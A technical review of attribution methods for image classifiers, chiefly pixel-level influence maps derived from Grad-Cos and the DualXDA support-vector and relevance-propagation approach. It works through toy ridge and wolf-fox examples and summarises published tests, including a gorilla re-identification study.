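The right standard depends on the task. Someone cleaning a dataset wants to find the images that distort the model, even if they look nothing like the test image. *Delta-Influence* (2026) keeps influence functions for this purpose and compares the scores before and after image transformations. If a transformation disrupts the link between a corrupted training image and the prediction it caused, that image's influence should fall sharply, which distinguishes it from images whose scores stay high.

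## Computing an influence map over a training image

Bacha and George rank the training images by Grad-Cos, then differentiate a high-scoring image's score with respect to its pixels to find which ones account for the score. This gives an influence map, a heatmap over one training image for one test image.

### The algorithm

The trained parameters θ\* stay fixed throughout. The training image is x, and its label never changes.

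1. Compute the loss gradient of the test image, g_test = ∇θ L(z_test, θ\*).
2. Compute the gradient g of every training image in the same way, and sort the images by their Grad-Cos score S, the cosine of the angle between g and g_test. A small training step on an image near the top should lower the test loss, and a step on one near the bottom should raise it.
3. Choose an image x from either end of the list and differentiate its score with respect to each of its pixel values:

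   M(x) = ∇ₓ S(x, z_test)

4. Add random noise to x, repeat step 3 on n such copies, and average the maps:

   M̄(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ M(x + noiseⱼ)

Step 4 is SmoothGrad, with noise of standard deviation σ. A positive value in the map means brightening that pixel would turn the training gradient towards the test gradient.

A 224 by 224 colour photograph yields 150,528 derivatives, three for each pixel, and the analyst must decide how to display them. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce derivatives of opposite sign. It also capped the largest values at the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black.

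### The mixed derivative

The score depends on the training pixels only through the gradient g. Computing the map therefore requires the mixed derivative ∇ₓ∇θL, the derivative of the training loss first with respect to the parameters and then the pixels.

For example, take a model with one pixel x and one weight w, which predicts wx and has the loss ½(wx − y)². The gradient for the weight is the error times the pixel, (wx − y)x. With w = 0.5, x = 2 and y = 3, the error is −2 and the gradient is −4. The derivative of this gradient with respect to the pixel has two parts:

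(wx − y) + wx = −2 + 1 = −1

The −2 arises because the pixel multiplies the error, and the +1 arises because a brighter pixel also changes the error. An influence map combines both effects, even though only the −2 reflects the pixel's role as an input to the weight.

The ResNet-18 network that Bacha and George use has about 11 million parameters, so its full table of mixed derivatives for one photograph would have about 1.7 trillion entries. The chain rule makes it unnecessary to write the table down:

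∇ₓS = vᵀ ∇ₓ∇θL, where v = (u − S·ĝ) / ‖g‖

Here u and ĝ are the test and training gradients, each scaled to length 1. The vector v is the component of u perpendicular to ĝ, divided by the training gradient's original length. It has one entry per model parameter.

A program then computes the map by double backpropagation:

1. Run the training image through the network and backpropagate the loss to the parameters. This gives g. Keep a record of every operation in this backward pass.
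2. Multiply g by v, treating v as a constant, to get a single number.
3. Backpropagate from that number through the recorded operations to the pixels.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes double backpropagation as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep, formed by joining the original network's forward and backward passes.

For smooth networks, differentiating in the opposite order gives the same result. The influence map is therefore also the change in an ordinary heatmap of the training loss when the parameters move a tiny step along v, divided by the step size.

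Koh and Liang used the same mixed derivative in 2017, with v = H⁻¹g_test instead of the Grad-Cos vector. In their attack on a classifier of dogs and fish, they nudged every pixel of a training image according to the sign of its derivative, retrained the last layer, and repeated this up to 100 times. Altering one of the 1,800 training images, by amounts too small to see, flipped the model's prediction on 57% of the 591 test images it had classified correctly, and altering ten flipped all but one of them.

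Like the later edits to CIFAR-10 images, this suggests that the derivative predicts the effect of small changes, at least when only the last layer is retrained. But the edits were invisible, so the pixels with large derivatives may not form a part of the image that a person would recognise.

Koh and Liang also used the derivative to explain a model's predictions on tabular data about hospital patients. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving three who had been readmitted to hospital and one who had not. The model then wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one of these misclassified children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The derivative showed that the feature marking a patient as a child contributed much of this influence. The model's weights alone would not have revealed this, because 14 of the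 127 features had larger weights.

### The computation for one map

A benchmark in ICLR Blogposts found that multiplying a Hessian by a vector, which also requires differentiating a gradient, took two to four times as long as computing an ordinary gradient and needed two to three times the memory. If the mixed derivative takes about as long, an influence map with 50 noisy copies takes as long as computing 100 to 200 gradients, or one to two seconds at 10 milliseconds per gradient. For a vision transformer in PyTorch, the slowdown was four to five times, which would raise the total to 200 to 250 gradients.

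Ranking 5,000 training photographs takes 5,000 gradients. If each map needs 200 gradients, drawing maps for the top three photographs adds at most 12% to the work. An analyst with many test images can reuse the training gradients for the ranking, but each pair of test and training images still needs its own map.

Bacha and George chose derivatives over masking partly because derivatives need less computation. This is true for single pixels, where masking would take 50,176 gradients. But masking patches of 16 by 16 pixels one at a time takes only 196 gradients, about as much computation as a smoothed derivative map.

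### Maps on Pascal VOC

Bacha and George tested the method on Pascal VOC 2012, whose photographs contain objects from 20 categories, often away from the centre. They trained a ResNet-18, already pretrained on the much larger ImageNet photograph collection, for five more passes on images with only one labelled category. They computed each map using 50 noisy copies, with σ set to 10% of the pixel range.

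In the paper's examples, the maps for the three highest-ranked training images mostly highlight the object that also appears in the test image. We would hope to see this, but it doesn't confirm that the model learned the class from those pixels, because a heatmap that simply outlined the main object in every photograph would look similar.

A further experiment partly addresses this concern. Bacha and George allowed photographs with several labels and chose a training image containing both a person and a dog. The map highlighted the dog when the test image was labelled "dog" and the person when the test image was labelled "person". A second photograph, with a cat and a person, gave the same pattern. The maps therefore depend on the test image as well as the training image.

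The map's dependence on the test image may come entirely from the labels. In a model that scores each class separately, the loss on a photograph is usually a sum of one term per class, and the gradient of a dog test image mainly matches the dog term. Ordinary heatmaps for the "dog" and "person" scores of the same training photograph would probably differ in much the same way, without any test image. A harder test would compare the maps for two test images of dogs, one photographed from the front and the other from behind.

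### Layers and architectures

Bacha and George also computed maps at intermediate layers, where the network represents an image as a coarse grid with many channels. In the third of ResNet-18's four groups of layers, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels when the map is enlarged to the size of the photograph. They averaged the absolute derivatives over the channels.

The maps became smoother in deeper layers, as we would expect from enlarging a smaller grid. They kept highlighting the same object until the last group of layers, where the highlighted area spread over more of the image. This agreement between layers is mildly reassuring, because a pattern that appears at several depths is less likely to be pixel noise.

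The layer maps use a different score, however. They compare the gradients with respect to the two images' activations, the values inside the network, instead of the gradients with respect to its parameters. A convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so its parameter gradient adds up contributions from all positions. The activation gradient keeps the positions separate. If the dog is on the left in the test image and on the right in the training image, the parameter gradients can still match while the activation gradients do not. A layer map therefore isn't simply a lower-resolution version of the pixel map. (The printed formula also uses the training loss for both gradients. The gradient for the test image should presumably use the test loss.)

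Bacha and George then compared ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using 20 noisy copies. ResNet-50's maps looked slightly less noisy than ResNet-18's, which they attribute to its greater depth and the larger area of the image that each unit can respond to. They compared only a few examples by eye, so the difference may not hold generally.

The vision transformer's maps were visibly blocky. The derivatives for all the pixels in a 16 by 16 patch pass through that patch's single token, so the whole patch tends to be bright or dark. It makes more sense to read such a map as 196 patch scores than as 50,176 pixel scores.

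### Noise and smoothing

Smilkov and colleagues suggest that unsmoothed maps are speckled because a network's derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. When they moved gradually between two correctly classified images that a person could not tell apart, the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Averaging over noisy copies gives the typical derivative near the image instead of the value at one exact point. It does not blur neighbouring pixels together, so the averaged map can still have sharp edges.

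Bacha and George tried five noise levels (σ), from 0 to 50% of the pixel range, with 1 to 100 copies, on a pair of cat images. They recommend a σ between 5% and 20% and about 50 copies. Similarly, Smilkov and colleagues preferred 10% to 20% noise for ordinary heatmaps and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

Both groups chose these settings by looking at the maps. Smilkov and colleagues note that there is no correct map to compare against, and that the speckle could accurately describe how the network works. If an analyst adjusts the noise until the map outlines the cat, the outline is no longer independent evidence that the cat mattered.

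The noise can also add errors, because it pushes a pure white pixel outside the valid range in about half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these out-of-range samples as a separate source of noise and adapts the sampling to reduce it. Their share was as high as 12.6% in its experiment.

Smoothing an influence map raises a further problem that ordinary heatmaps don't have. ResNets are built from ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. For example, a unit with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1 outputs max(0, x − 1). As x rises past 1, the gradient of the output with respect to the weight and bias jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The influence score can jump with it, even though the output is continuous.

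A derivative gives the slope on one side of a jump but doesn't capture the jump. In this example, double backpropagation gives (0, 0) below the threshold and (1, 0) above it. Averaging over noisy copies does not recover the jump, because every copy falls on one side or the other. The score is differentiable almost everywhere, as Bacha and George say, but its derivatives may not account for how it changes across an image.

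We don't know how much the jumps matter in a real ResNet. Koh and Liang met a related problem with the hinge loss, which has a sharp corner. Influence functions computed with the original loss poorly predicted the effects of retraining, but predictions from a smoothed version had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual effects. An analyst could try the same with influence maps by replacing the ReLUs with smooth units when computing the derivative.

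### Sensitivity and contribution in the ridge example

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) distinguish how strongly an output responds to a small change in a feature from how much the feature contributes to the output. Their example is two investments of x₁ and x₂, whose total value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The total is far more sensitive to x₂, but if someone invests 10,000 in the first and 100 in the second, the first contributes 10,500 and the second only 1,000.

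SmoothGrad measures how sensitive a prediction is to each feature, not how much the feature contributes to it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tested it on a regression with known effects. Smoothing made the derivatives less variable, but they still measured each feature's slope, regardless of the feature's value.

The ridge regression from the first section shows what this means for an influence map. The informative training point (0, 2) produced the whole prediction of 2.4 at the test point (0, 3), through its second feature. The calculations below are new. With the trained weights and the Hessian held fixed, the influence of a training point (x₁, x₂) with label 2 is

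I = −0.6 · x₂ · (0.9x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 2)

The bracketed term is the model's error on the point. At (0, 2), the formula gives the influence of 0.48 and the derivatives from the earlier section, −1.08 for the irrelevant first feature and −0.72 for the second.

The derivative for the second feature is negative, even though this feature is the only source of the influence, because the derivative measures only the slope at x₂ = 2. As x₂ rises from 0, the influence climbs from 0 to 0.75 at x₂ = 1.25, then falls to 0.48 at x₂ = 2 as the error shrinks.

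Grad-Cos fails differently, producing a blank map for the one training point that explains the prediction. The test gradient, (0, −1.8), and the training gradient, (0, −0.8), are parallel, so the score is at its maximum of 1 and both derivatives are zero.

The formula for v shows that this is a general property. When the two gradients are parallel, u equals S·ĝ and v is zero. If the training set contains an exact copy of the test image with the same label, the copy ranks first but its unsmoothed map is blank, however much the model relies on it. Near-copies have weak maps too, because the length of v contains the factor √(1 − S²), which is 0.87 for a score of 0.5, 0.44 for 0.9 and 0.14 for 0.99. Stretching every heatmap to the full colour range would hide these differences in strength.

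Smoothing helps only a little in the ridge example. With noise of 0.1, which is 5% of the range from 0 to 2, the second feature's average derivative becomes about 0.001, and the first feature's stays near zero. But with 50 copies, the first feature's average typically differs from zero by about 0.004, which is larger than the correct signal. Reducing this error to the size of the signal would take about 400 copies. Taking absolute values before averaging would make the result worse, since the first feature's derivatives would no longer cancel.

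Bacha and George motivate their method with the same ridge regression, but the decomposition that gives the right answer there splits each training point's coefficient αᵢ into one term per feature, rather than taking a pixel derivative of Grad-Cos. With the Hessian held fixed, the derivative of this coefficient is (0, 0.6) for every training point, including those that contain nothing about the second feature. The decomposition singles out the informative point only because it multiplies this derivative by the point's own feature values. The example therefore supports multiplying by the input, which the image method does not do.

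### Multiplying by the input or following a path

The method known as gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. In a linear model, such as the one for the two investments, this gives the exact contributions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that it is the only attribution for a linear model that satisfies three common requirements, including that the contributions add up to the output.

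This justification doesn't apply to influence scores. Even when the model is linear, a training point's influence is not a linear function of its features, because the features affect both the input and the error. In the ridge example, gradient × input correctly assigns zero to the first feature but 2 · (−0.72) = −1.44 to the second. The actual influence is 0.48, so the second feature's contribution has the wrong sign and three times the magnitude.

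Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this error. The method starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the derivative along a straight line to the real image:

contribution of pixel k = (xₖ − x′ₖ) · average of ∂S/∂xₖ between x′ and x

The contributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In the ridge example with a baseline of zero, the second feature's derivative falls steadily from 1.2 to −0.72. Its average is 0.24, so the feature contributes 2 · 0.24 = 0.48, which is the whole influence.

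| Method on the informative point | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Exact share of the prediction | 0 | 2.40 |
| Influence function, derivative | −1.08 | −0.72 |
| Influence function, gradient × input | 0 | −1.44 |
| Influence function, integrated gradients | 0 | 0.48 |
| Grad-Cos, derivative | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-Cos, gradient × input | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients identifies the right feature, but it can only divide up the influence function's score, which was already five times too small.

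Neither gradient × input nor integrating from a baseline of zero fixes Grad-Cos in this linear model, even when the gradients aren't parallel. With the informative point moved to (1, 2), the Grad-Cos score is 0.89, but gradient × input gives −0.18 for the first feature and +0.18 for the second, which add up to zero. The sum is always zero because multiplying all of a point's features by the same factor normally changes the length of its gradient but not its direction, so the cosine stays the same. Integrating from zero fails because the gradient at an all-zero point is zero, which leaves the cosine undefined.

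In a deep network, a black training image usually does have a gradient, so the integral exists, but the choice of baseline causes another problem. For ordinary heatmaps, analysts choose a baseline on which the model's output is near zero. A black image labelled "dog" may still have a high Grad-Cos score with a test dog, because the shared label helps to align the gradients. Integrated gradients would then explain only the difference between that score and the real training image's score, leaving out whatever the label contributes. The result also depends on the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths between the same two images also satisfy completeness, so the total does not determine each pixel's share.

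Both repairs can also make a map look better than it is. Multiplying by the pixel values copies some of the photograph's edges into the heatmap, and Smilkov and colleagues point out that this alone may make the result look sharper. Pixels close to the reference value also disappear from the map. If black is zero, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the same effect in a simulated physical system, where two of the variables get little attribution whenever they are near zero. Developers often subtract the dataset's average colour before training, and then pixels of that colour disappear instead.

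The completeness of integrated gradients does not guarantee a more useful map. The available comparison with plain gradients on training examples comes from text. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for the numerical ratings in film reviews, switching from plain to integrated gradients lowered the success rate from 98% to 78% with one way of ranking the training texts and from 84% to 53% with another. When they looked for words shared between two sentences, integrated gradients did better, by two and nine percentage points.

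## Splitting a prediction with a support vector machine and relevance propagation

In the ridge example, the prediction is exactly a sum over training points, and each term divides among the features. A deep network has no such sum, but a small change to its last layer can provide one. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) replaces that layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose scores are sums over training images, and traces each term back to the pixels. DualDA, the first part of the method, computes the scores for whole images, and XDA, the second, draws the heatmaps.

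### A class score as a sum over training images

The last layer of a typical classifier takes a list of internal features and multiplies it by one list of weights per class. In the ResNet-50 that Yolcu and colleagues trained on animal photographs, the list has 2,048 features. DualDA keeps the network up to this point and fits new weights w_c for every class c by minimising

½ Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

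The penalty ξᵢ is zero if training image i scores at least 1 higher for its correct class than for any other class. This required lead is the margin. If the lead is smaller, ξᵢ is the shortfall. The constant C sets how much shortfalls matter compared with keeping the weights small.

At the minimum, the weights for each class are a weighted sum of the training images' features. If fᵢ is the feature list of training image i, the score of a test image for class c is therefore

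w_cᵀ f_test = Σᵢ λᵢ · (fᵢᵀ f_test)

Each term is the DualDA score of one training image, which is a coefficient λᵢ times the similarity between that image's features and those of the test image. The coefficient lies between 0 and C for images labelled c, and between −C and 0 for the others. It is zero for images that lie beyond the margin on the correct side. Images with non-zero coefficients are the support vectors.

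Suppose there are only two classes, wolf and fox, and two features, one for pointed ears and one for a visible snout. Wolf A, with its snout hidden, has features (2, 0), wolf B has (2, 1), wolf D has (3, 0) and the only fox has (0, 2). With C = 0.05, the solution is (0.2, −0.05) for the wolf weights and the same numbers with opposite signs for the fox weights. Wolf D has a lead of 1.2, so its coefficient is zero. The other three fall short of the margin and are support vectors. For a test wolf with features (2, 2), the wolf score splits as follows:

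| Training image | Coefficient | Similarity | Contribution | Through the ears | Through the snout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf A | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wolf B | 0.05 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fox | −0.05 | 4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Sum | | | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The snout lowers the wolf score overall because the negative contribution from the fox is larger than the positive one from wolf B.

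*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a similar sum. It refits the last layer with the original loss and a penalty on large weights. With cross-entropy, no training image has a loss of exactly zero, so every image gets some share of the score. The support vector machine gives most images no share, which leaves fewer for an analyst to inspect.

### From each term to a pair of heatmaps

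XDA starts from the amounts in the last two columns of the table and sends them back to the pixels by layer-wise relevance propagation. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed this method for ordinary heatmaps. A unit's relevance is its share of the output. The basic rule divides the relevance Rₖ of unit k among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed to it:

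share of input j = Rₖ · aⱼwⱼₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aⱼ is the value of input j, and wⱼₖ is the weight connecting it to unit k. The relevance of an input is the sum of its shares from all the units it feeds, and the procedure repeats layer by layer down to the pixels. Apart from what the bias terms absorb, every layer has the same total relevance. This property, called conservation, means that the pixel scores add up to the output.

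For each training image, XDA makes two backward passes, one using the network's activations on the test image and one using its activations on the training image. This produces two heatmaps, which show where each photograph contains the features behind the training image's contribution. Both passes start from the same amounts, which for wolf B are 0.2 for the ears and 0.1 for the snout, so the pixels in each heatmap add up to 0.3.

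The test maps also add up across training images. With the test image's activations fixed, the rules are linear in the starting relevance, so adding the maps gives the same result as adding the starting amounts and propagating the total. Those amounts total 0.4 for the ears and −0.1 for the snout, the same values from which an ordinary relevance map for "wolf" would start. The test maps therefore sum to the ordinary map, up to the difference between the support vector machine and the original last layer. The training maps can't be added this way because each one covers a different photograph.

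### The wolf and the foxes

In one of Yolcu and colleagues' examples, the network correctly labelled a photograph "wolf". In the ordinary relevance map, the ears, the fur and parts of the background supported the label, but the eyes and snout counted against it. This is surprising because the face is among a wolf's most recognisable parts.

The paired maps suggest an explanation. The four training images with the highest scores all showed wolves. In the first two, the snout was hidden or hard to see, and the test wolf's snout had negative or barely positive relevance in the matching maps. In the other two, the face was clearly visible, and the snout had strongly positive relevance in both images of each pair. The training images with the most negative scores all showed foxes, and their maps marked the eyes and snout. Yolcu and colleagues conclude that the network associates this kind of face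 more with foxes than with wolves.

This hypothesis is more specific than an ordinary heatmap or a list of training images would give, but the paper did not test it by changing the fox photographs and retraining. The maps also don't show whether the background is a shortcut, since all the top wolves stood in grass or leaves.

In another case, the test photograph showed a dalmatian. The training image with the most negative score was labeled "collie" but showed a dalmatian beside the collie. The heatmap on this training image gave the dalmatian negative relevance and the collie positive relevance. The score alone would not have shown that the dalmatian made it negative.

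Yolcu and colleagues also checked the maps by erasing parts of a handwritten 2. Of its five highest-scoring training images, only the first three had a similar upper arc. Erasing the base of the test digit lowered the scores of those three by about 60% on average and those of the other two by about 70%. Erasing the arc lowered them by about 67% and 51%, respectively. The differences are in the direction the maps suggest, but they are modest, and the check covers only one digit. It also altered only the test image, so it provides little evidence about the maps on the training images.

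### How the propagation rules shape the maps

Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how a rule divides it. Take a unit with a relevance of 2 whose three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Z-plus rule (positive contributions only) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Absolute contributions | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
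| Flat rule (equal shares) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Every row adds up to 2. Bach and colleagues use a rule based on absolute contributions as a cautionary example, because it gives inputs the same sign as the prediction even when they count against it. They point out that conservation does not guarantee that a map is unique or meaningful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that under some rules an input with no effect on the output can still get relevance, although using different rules in different layers has produced more faithful maps in practice.

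XDA uses the flat rule in the first layer, the z-plus rule in the other convolutional layers, and the basic rule with a small stabilising constant in the fully connected layers. For the VGG-16 network behind the wolf example, Yolcu and colleagues extended the flat rule to the first ten layers to make the heatmaps easier to read. Those layers then spread relevance evenly regardless of what they computed, so the maps are smooth partly because of this choice.

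The z-plus rule has a more serious weakness. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) rewired a network without changing its outputs, and the rule then assigned nearly all the relevance to image regions unconnected to the output being explained. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) showed that a long chain of z-plus layers converges to a rank-one matrix, which produces nearly the same pattern from any starting relevance. This may be why such maps can look convincing even though randomising the network's parameters hardly changes them, a combination that *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) also tries to explain.

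Convergence would be especially damaging for XDA, because the test maps for two training images differ only in their starting relevance. The maps did not fully converge in the wolf example, where the snout changed sign between maps while the ears stayed positive. An analyst using a deeper network should check that the maps still differ.

Even conservation can fail, because the z-plus rule has no positive contribution to pass relevance to when all of a unit's inputs contribute negatively. In tests on 200 photographs, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) found a median loss of 45% of the output in one network, at points where the network adds two branches that are both negative. A fallback rule for these points restored the total.

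### Computation time and the sparsity setting

DualDA took between 0.2 and 4 milliseconds per test image, because each score is a single product of two feature lists. LiSSA, the slowest influence method in the comparison, took 35 minutes per test image on the animal photographs, or almost seven weeks for all 2,000 images, even though it used only the last layer. The abstract of *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* reports a speed-up of up to 4,100,000 times, which compares DualDA with LiSSA on CIFAR-10 and excludes set-up time. With set-up included, DualDA was 175 to 520 times faster than the fastest influence function, depending on the dataset.

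These times cover only the scores. Each pair of heatmaps takes two more backward passes, far less computation than the 100 to 200 gradients needed for a smoothed influence map.

The constant C controls how many training images share the attribution. A large C leaves few support vectors. At C = 0.1 on the animal photographs, the top 0.1% of training images accounted for all of the attribution. A short list is easy to read, but it can omit most of the images that contain a shortcut, since the support vector machine can draw its boundary from only a few of them. On handwritten digits, DualDA failed to find the training images with a planted shortcut at three values of C from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, but found them perfectly at 10⁻⁹.

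A large C works better for other tasks. When Yolcu and colleagues retrained the animal classifier on only the highest-scoring 10% of photographs, it reached 87% accuracy with C = 10 and 57% with C = 10⁻⁹. They ranked DualDA against other methods using the best C for each test. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no test result to use for choosing C, so it makes sense to compare the top images at several values.

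### The surrogate and the fixed features

DualDA explains the support vector machine, which is a surrogate for the original last layer. Yolcu and colleagues compared the two by the angle between their weights, the angle between their class scores, and how often they predicted the same class. Agreement was high on all three datasets, and most measures peaked at C = 0.001. Very large values of C substantially lowered the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the animal photographs.

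They also tried to make representer points equally sparse by keeping only the largest coefficients. Agreement with the original model then fell quickly on the digits and the animal photographs, so fitting a sparse model worked better than cutting down a dense one.

High average agreement is reasonable evidence for the surrogate as a whole, but the surrogate and the original network may still disagree on a particular photograph. If the original network mistakes a wolf for a fox and the surrogate doesn't, the split cannot explain the mistake. An analyst can check for this by comparing the two models' class scores for that photograph before reading the heatmaps.

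A larger limitation is that the method takes the network's features as given. The training images also shaped those features, but the coefficients do not measure that effect. For example, zebra photographs that helped the network learn legs and manes get a score of zero for every test image if they now lie beyond the margin on the correct side. The heatmap on a training image shows where the finished network detects features, which may not be the regions it learned them from.

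*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) raises the same objection to representer points, noting that influence can be clearly visible in other layers but absent from the last. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) found that gradients from the first layer of language models gave better scores than gradients from the last layer, where the gradients of different examples tend to cancel. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) proves that including weights with strong cancellation can sometimes improve the scores, but neither result settles the question for images.

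### Contributions, derivatives and removal

Bacha and George's influence map measures sensitivity to small changes in the pixels, whereas XDA divides up an amount already part of the prediction. This additive approach does better in the ridge example, where the counterpart of DualDA's coefficient is the model's remaining error on a training point divided by the penalty strength. For the informative point (0, 2), the coefficient is 0.4 and the similarity to the test point (0, 3) is 6. The contribution is therefore 2.4, which is the whole prediction, and all of it comes through the second feature. The influence function estimated only 0.48. Two copies of the informative point would split the prediction equally, even though their leave-one-out scores are small. An exact copy of the test image, whose Grad-Cos map is blank, would keep its full contribution.

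However, the same prediction can have more than one exact split. The first section divided the ridge prediction by multiplying each training label by a coefficient. With the informative point moved to (1, 2), that split and the DualDA-style split disagree:

| Source of the contribution | Split by labels | Split by remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| Three points on the first axis, together | −1.06 | 0 |
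| Informative point, first feature | −0.35 | 0 |
| Informative point, second feature | 3.88 | 2.47 |
| Prediction at (0, 3) | 2.47 | 2.47 |

The right-hand column is easier to read, but it shows zero for the three points on the first axis, which do affect the prediction. Retraining without them raises the prediction from 2.47 to 3.00, so their actual effect is −0.53, which matches neither column.

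DualDA has a formal link to influence functions. Yolcu and colleagues prove that an image's score equals the rate at which the surrogate's output changes as the image loses weight, as long as the image does not lie exactly on the margin. This condition can exclude many images, because every support vector lies exactly on the margin if C is large and the classes separate cleanly.

The result also applies to small changes in weight, not to removal. In the wolf example, removing the fox and refitting raises the wolf score from 0.3 to 0.5, which exactly matches the fox's contribution of −0.2. Removing wolf B lowers the score by only 0.17, although its contribution was 0.3. Without wolf B, wolf D no longer lies outside the margin, so it becomes a support vector and offsets part of the drop.

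### Tracing a learned concept in gorilla photographs

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, applied this kind of attribution to a concept inside a network instead of to its predictions. Their vision transformer, fine-tuned from the pretrained model DINOv3, recognises individual gorillas in camera-trap images. Its training included no labels for sex. They tested whether linear classifiers, or probes, fitted to its internal features could distinguish males from females. On gorillas used in neither the fine-tuning nor the probe's training, the probe ranked a random male and female in the right order 91% of the time.

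They then split the probe's output into contributions from its training images. When the probe is itself a support vector machine, this split explains the probe without a surrogate. Blackbacks, which are maturing males, were four times as common among the support vectors as in the training images overall. They can be hard to tell from adult females and lie close to the boundary. A support vector machine gives non-zero coefficients only to images near the boundary or on its wrong side, so the finding identifies the difficult cases, but some overrepresentation of such cases is expected from the method.

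Nolting and colleagues also removed each gorilla in turn and refitted the probe. No removal changed the probe's performance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.016. Removing the gorillas with the largest contributions had the largest effects, but some of these removals improved the probe. A large contribution therefore did not mean that a gorilla was necessary for the probe's performance, or even that it helped.

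The DualXDA heatmaps mostly marked the face and sex-related parts of the body. In images of females nursing an infant, they often marked the infant too. An infant is good evidence that the adult is female, but a probe that relies on the infant could do worse on females without one. Nolting and colleagues call this reliance a potential shortcut, but they did not test it by removing the infants from the images.

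To get usable maps, Nolting and colleagues used propagation rules designed for transformers and took each image's average colour as the reference colour. With black as the reference, the maps were uninformative for dark gorillas on bright backgrounds.

Even then, the test maps for different training images were often almost identical, apart from a sign that depended on the training image's label. This happened because the network gave all the gorilla images similar features, so the starting relevances for different support vectors were nearly proportional to each other. Matching test maps from such a network are therefore not independent evidence.

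The study also illustrates the problem of fixed features. A probe on DINOv3 before it was fine-tuned on gorilla identities separated the sexes about as well as a probe on the fine-tuned model. The support vectors show which gorilla photographs set the probe's boundary, but the features it uses came largely from DINOv3's earlier training images, which the attribution did not cover.

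## Tests of the maps: inserted pixels, planted shortcuts and misclassified images

To test their influence maps, Bacha and George checked whether the marked pixels are more useful to a network than random pixels, and used the maps to explain errors, some of which they had caused with a planted shortcut. The results suggest that the maps contain real information about how a training image affects a test image, but don't establish that the network learned a feature from the marked region, because Bacha and George did not remove such regions from the training set and retrain the network.

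### The insertion test

The insertion test uses CIFAR-10 and works as follows:

1. Train a small convolutional network for ten passes on 90% of the training images. The other 5,000 images form a pool that the network never sees.
2. Pick 50 test images at random. For each one, take the 20 pool images with the highest Grad-Cos scores, which gives 1,000 pairs.
3. Compute an influence map for each pair, smoothed over 30 noisy copies.
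4. Keep the top k% of the pool image's pixels according to the map, and fill the rest with the dataset mean. As a control, keep a random k% instead.
5. Train the network for one gradient step on the masked image, and measure how much the loss on the test image changes.

A negative change means that the step helped. If the maps are right, their pixels should lower the loss more than random pixels do:

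| Pixels kept | Change with random pixels | Change with the map's pixels | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 | −0.116 to −0.030 |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 | −0.215 to −0.108 |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 | −0.164 to −0.068 |
| 40% | +0.050 | −0.052 | −0.103 | −0.147 to −0.059 |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.100 to −0.015 |
| 60% | −0.031 | −0.086 | −0.055 | −0.096 to −0.013 |
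| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 | −0.057 to +0.016 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 | |

The map's pixels did better at every level from 10% to 60%. At 70% the interval includes zero, which is unsurprising because the two selections then share about 70% of their pixels.

The influence maps could have failed this test because they measure sensitivity to small changes, whereas the test replaces pixels outright. The ridge example showed that the two can give completely different results.

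### What one step on a new image measures

In their list of contributions, Bacha and George say they validated the method by "masking training images and retraining", but the test involves only one further step on one image. Grad-Cos also describes a single step, so the test compares the map with the quantity that the score approximates. Training without the region could have a quite different effect.

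Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, continued training a finished network for multiple steps with and without one training example. They compared the test losses, averaging over 100 random orders of the data. Grad-Cos agreed less with these measurements as training continued, so a single step is a favourable setting for it. Agreement was also much lower on CIFAR-10 than on tabular data.

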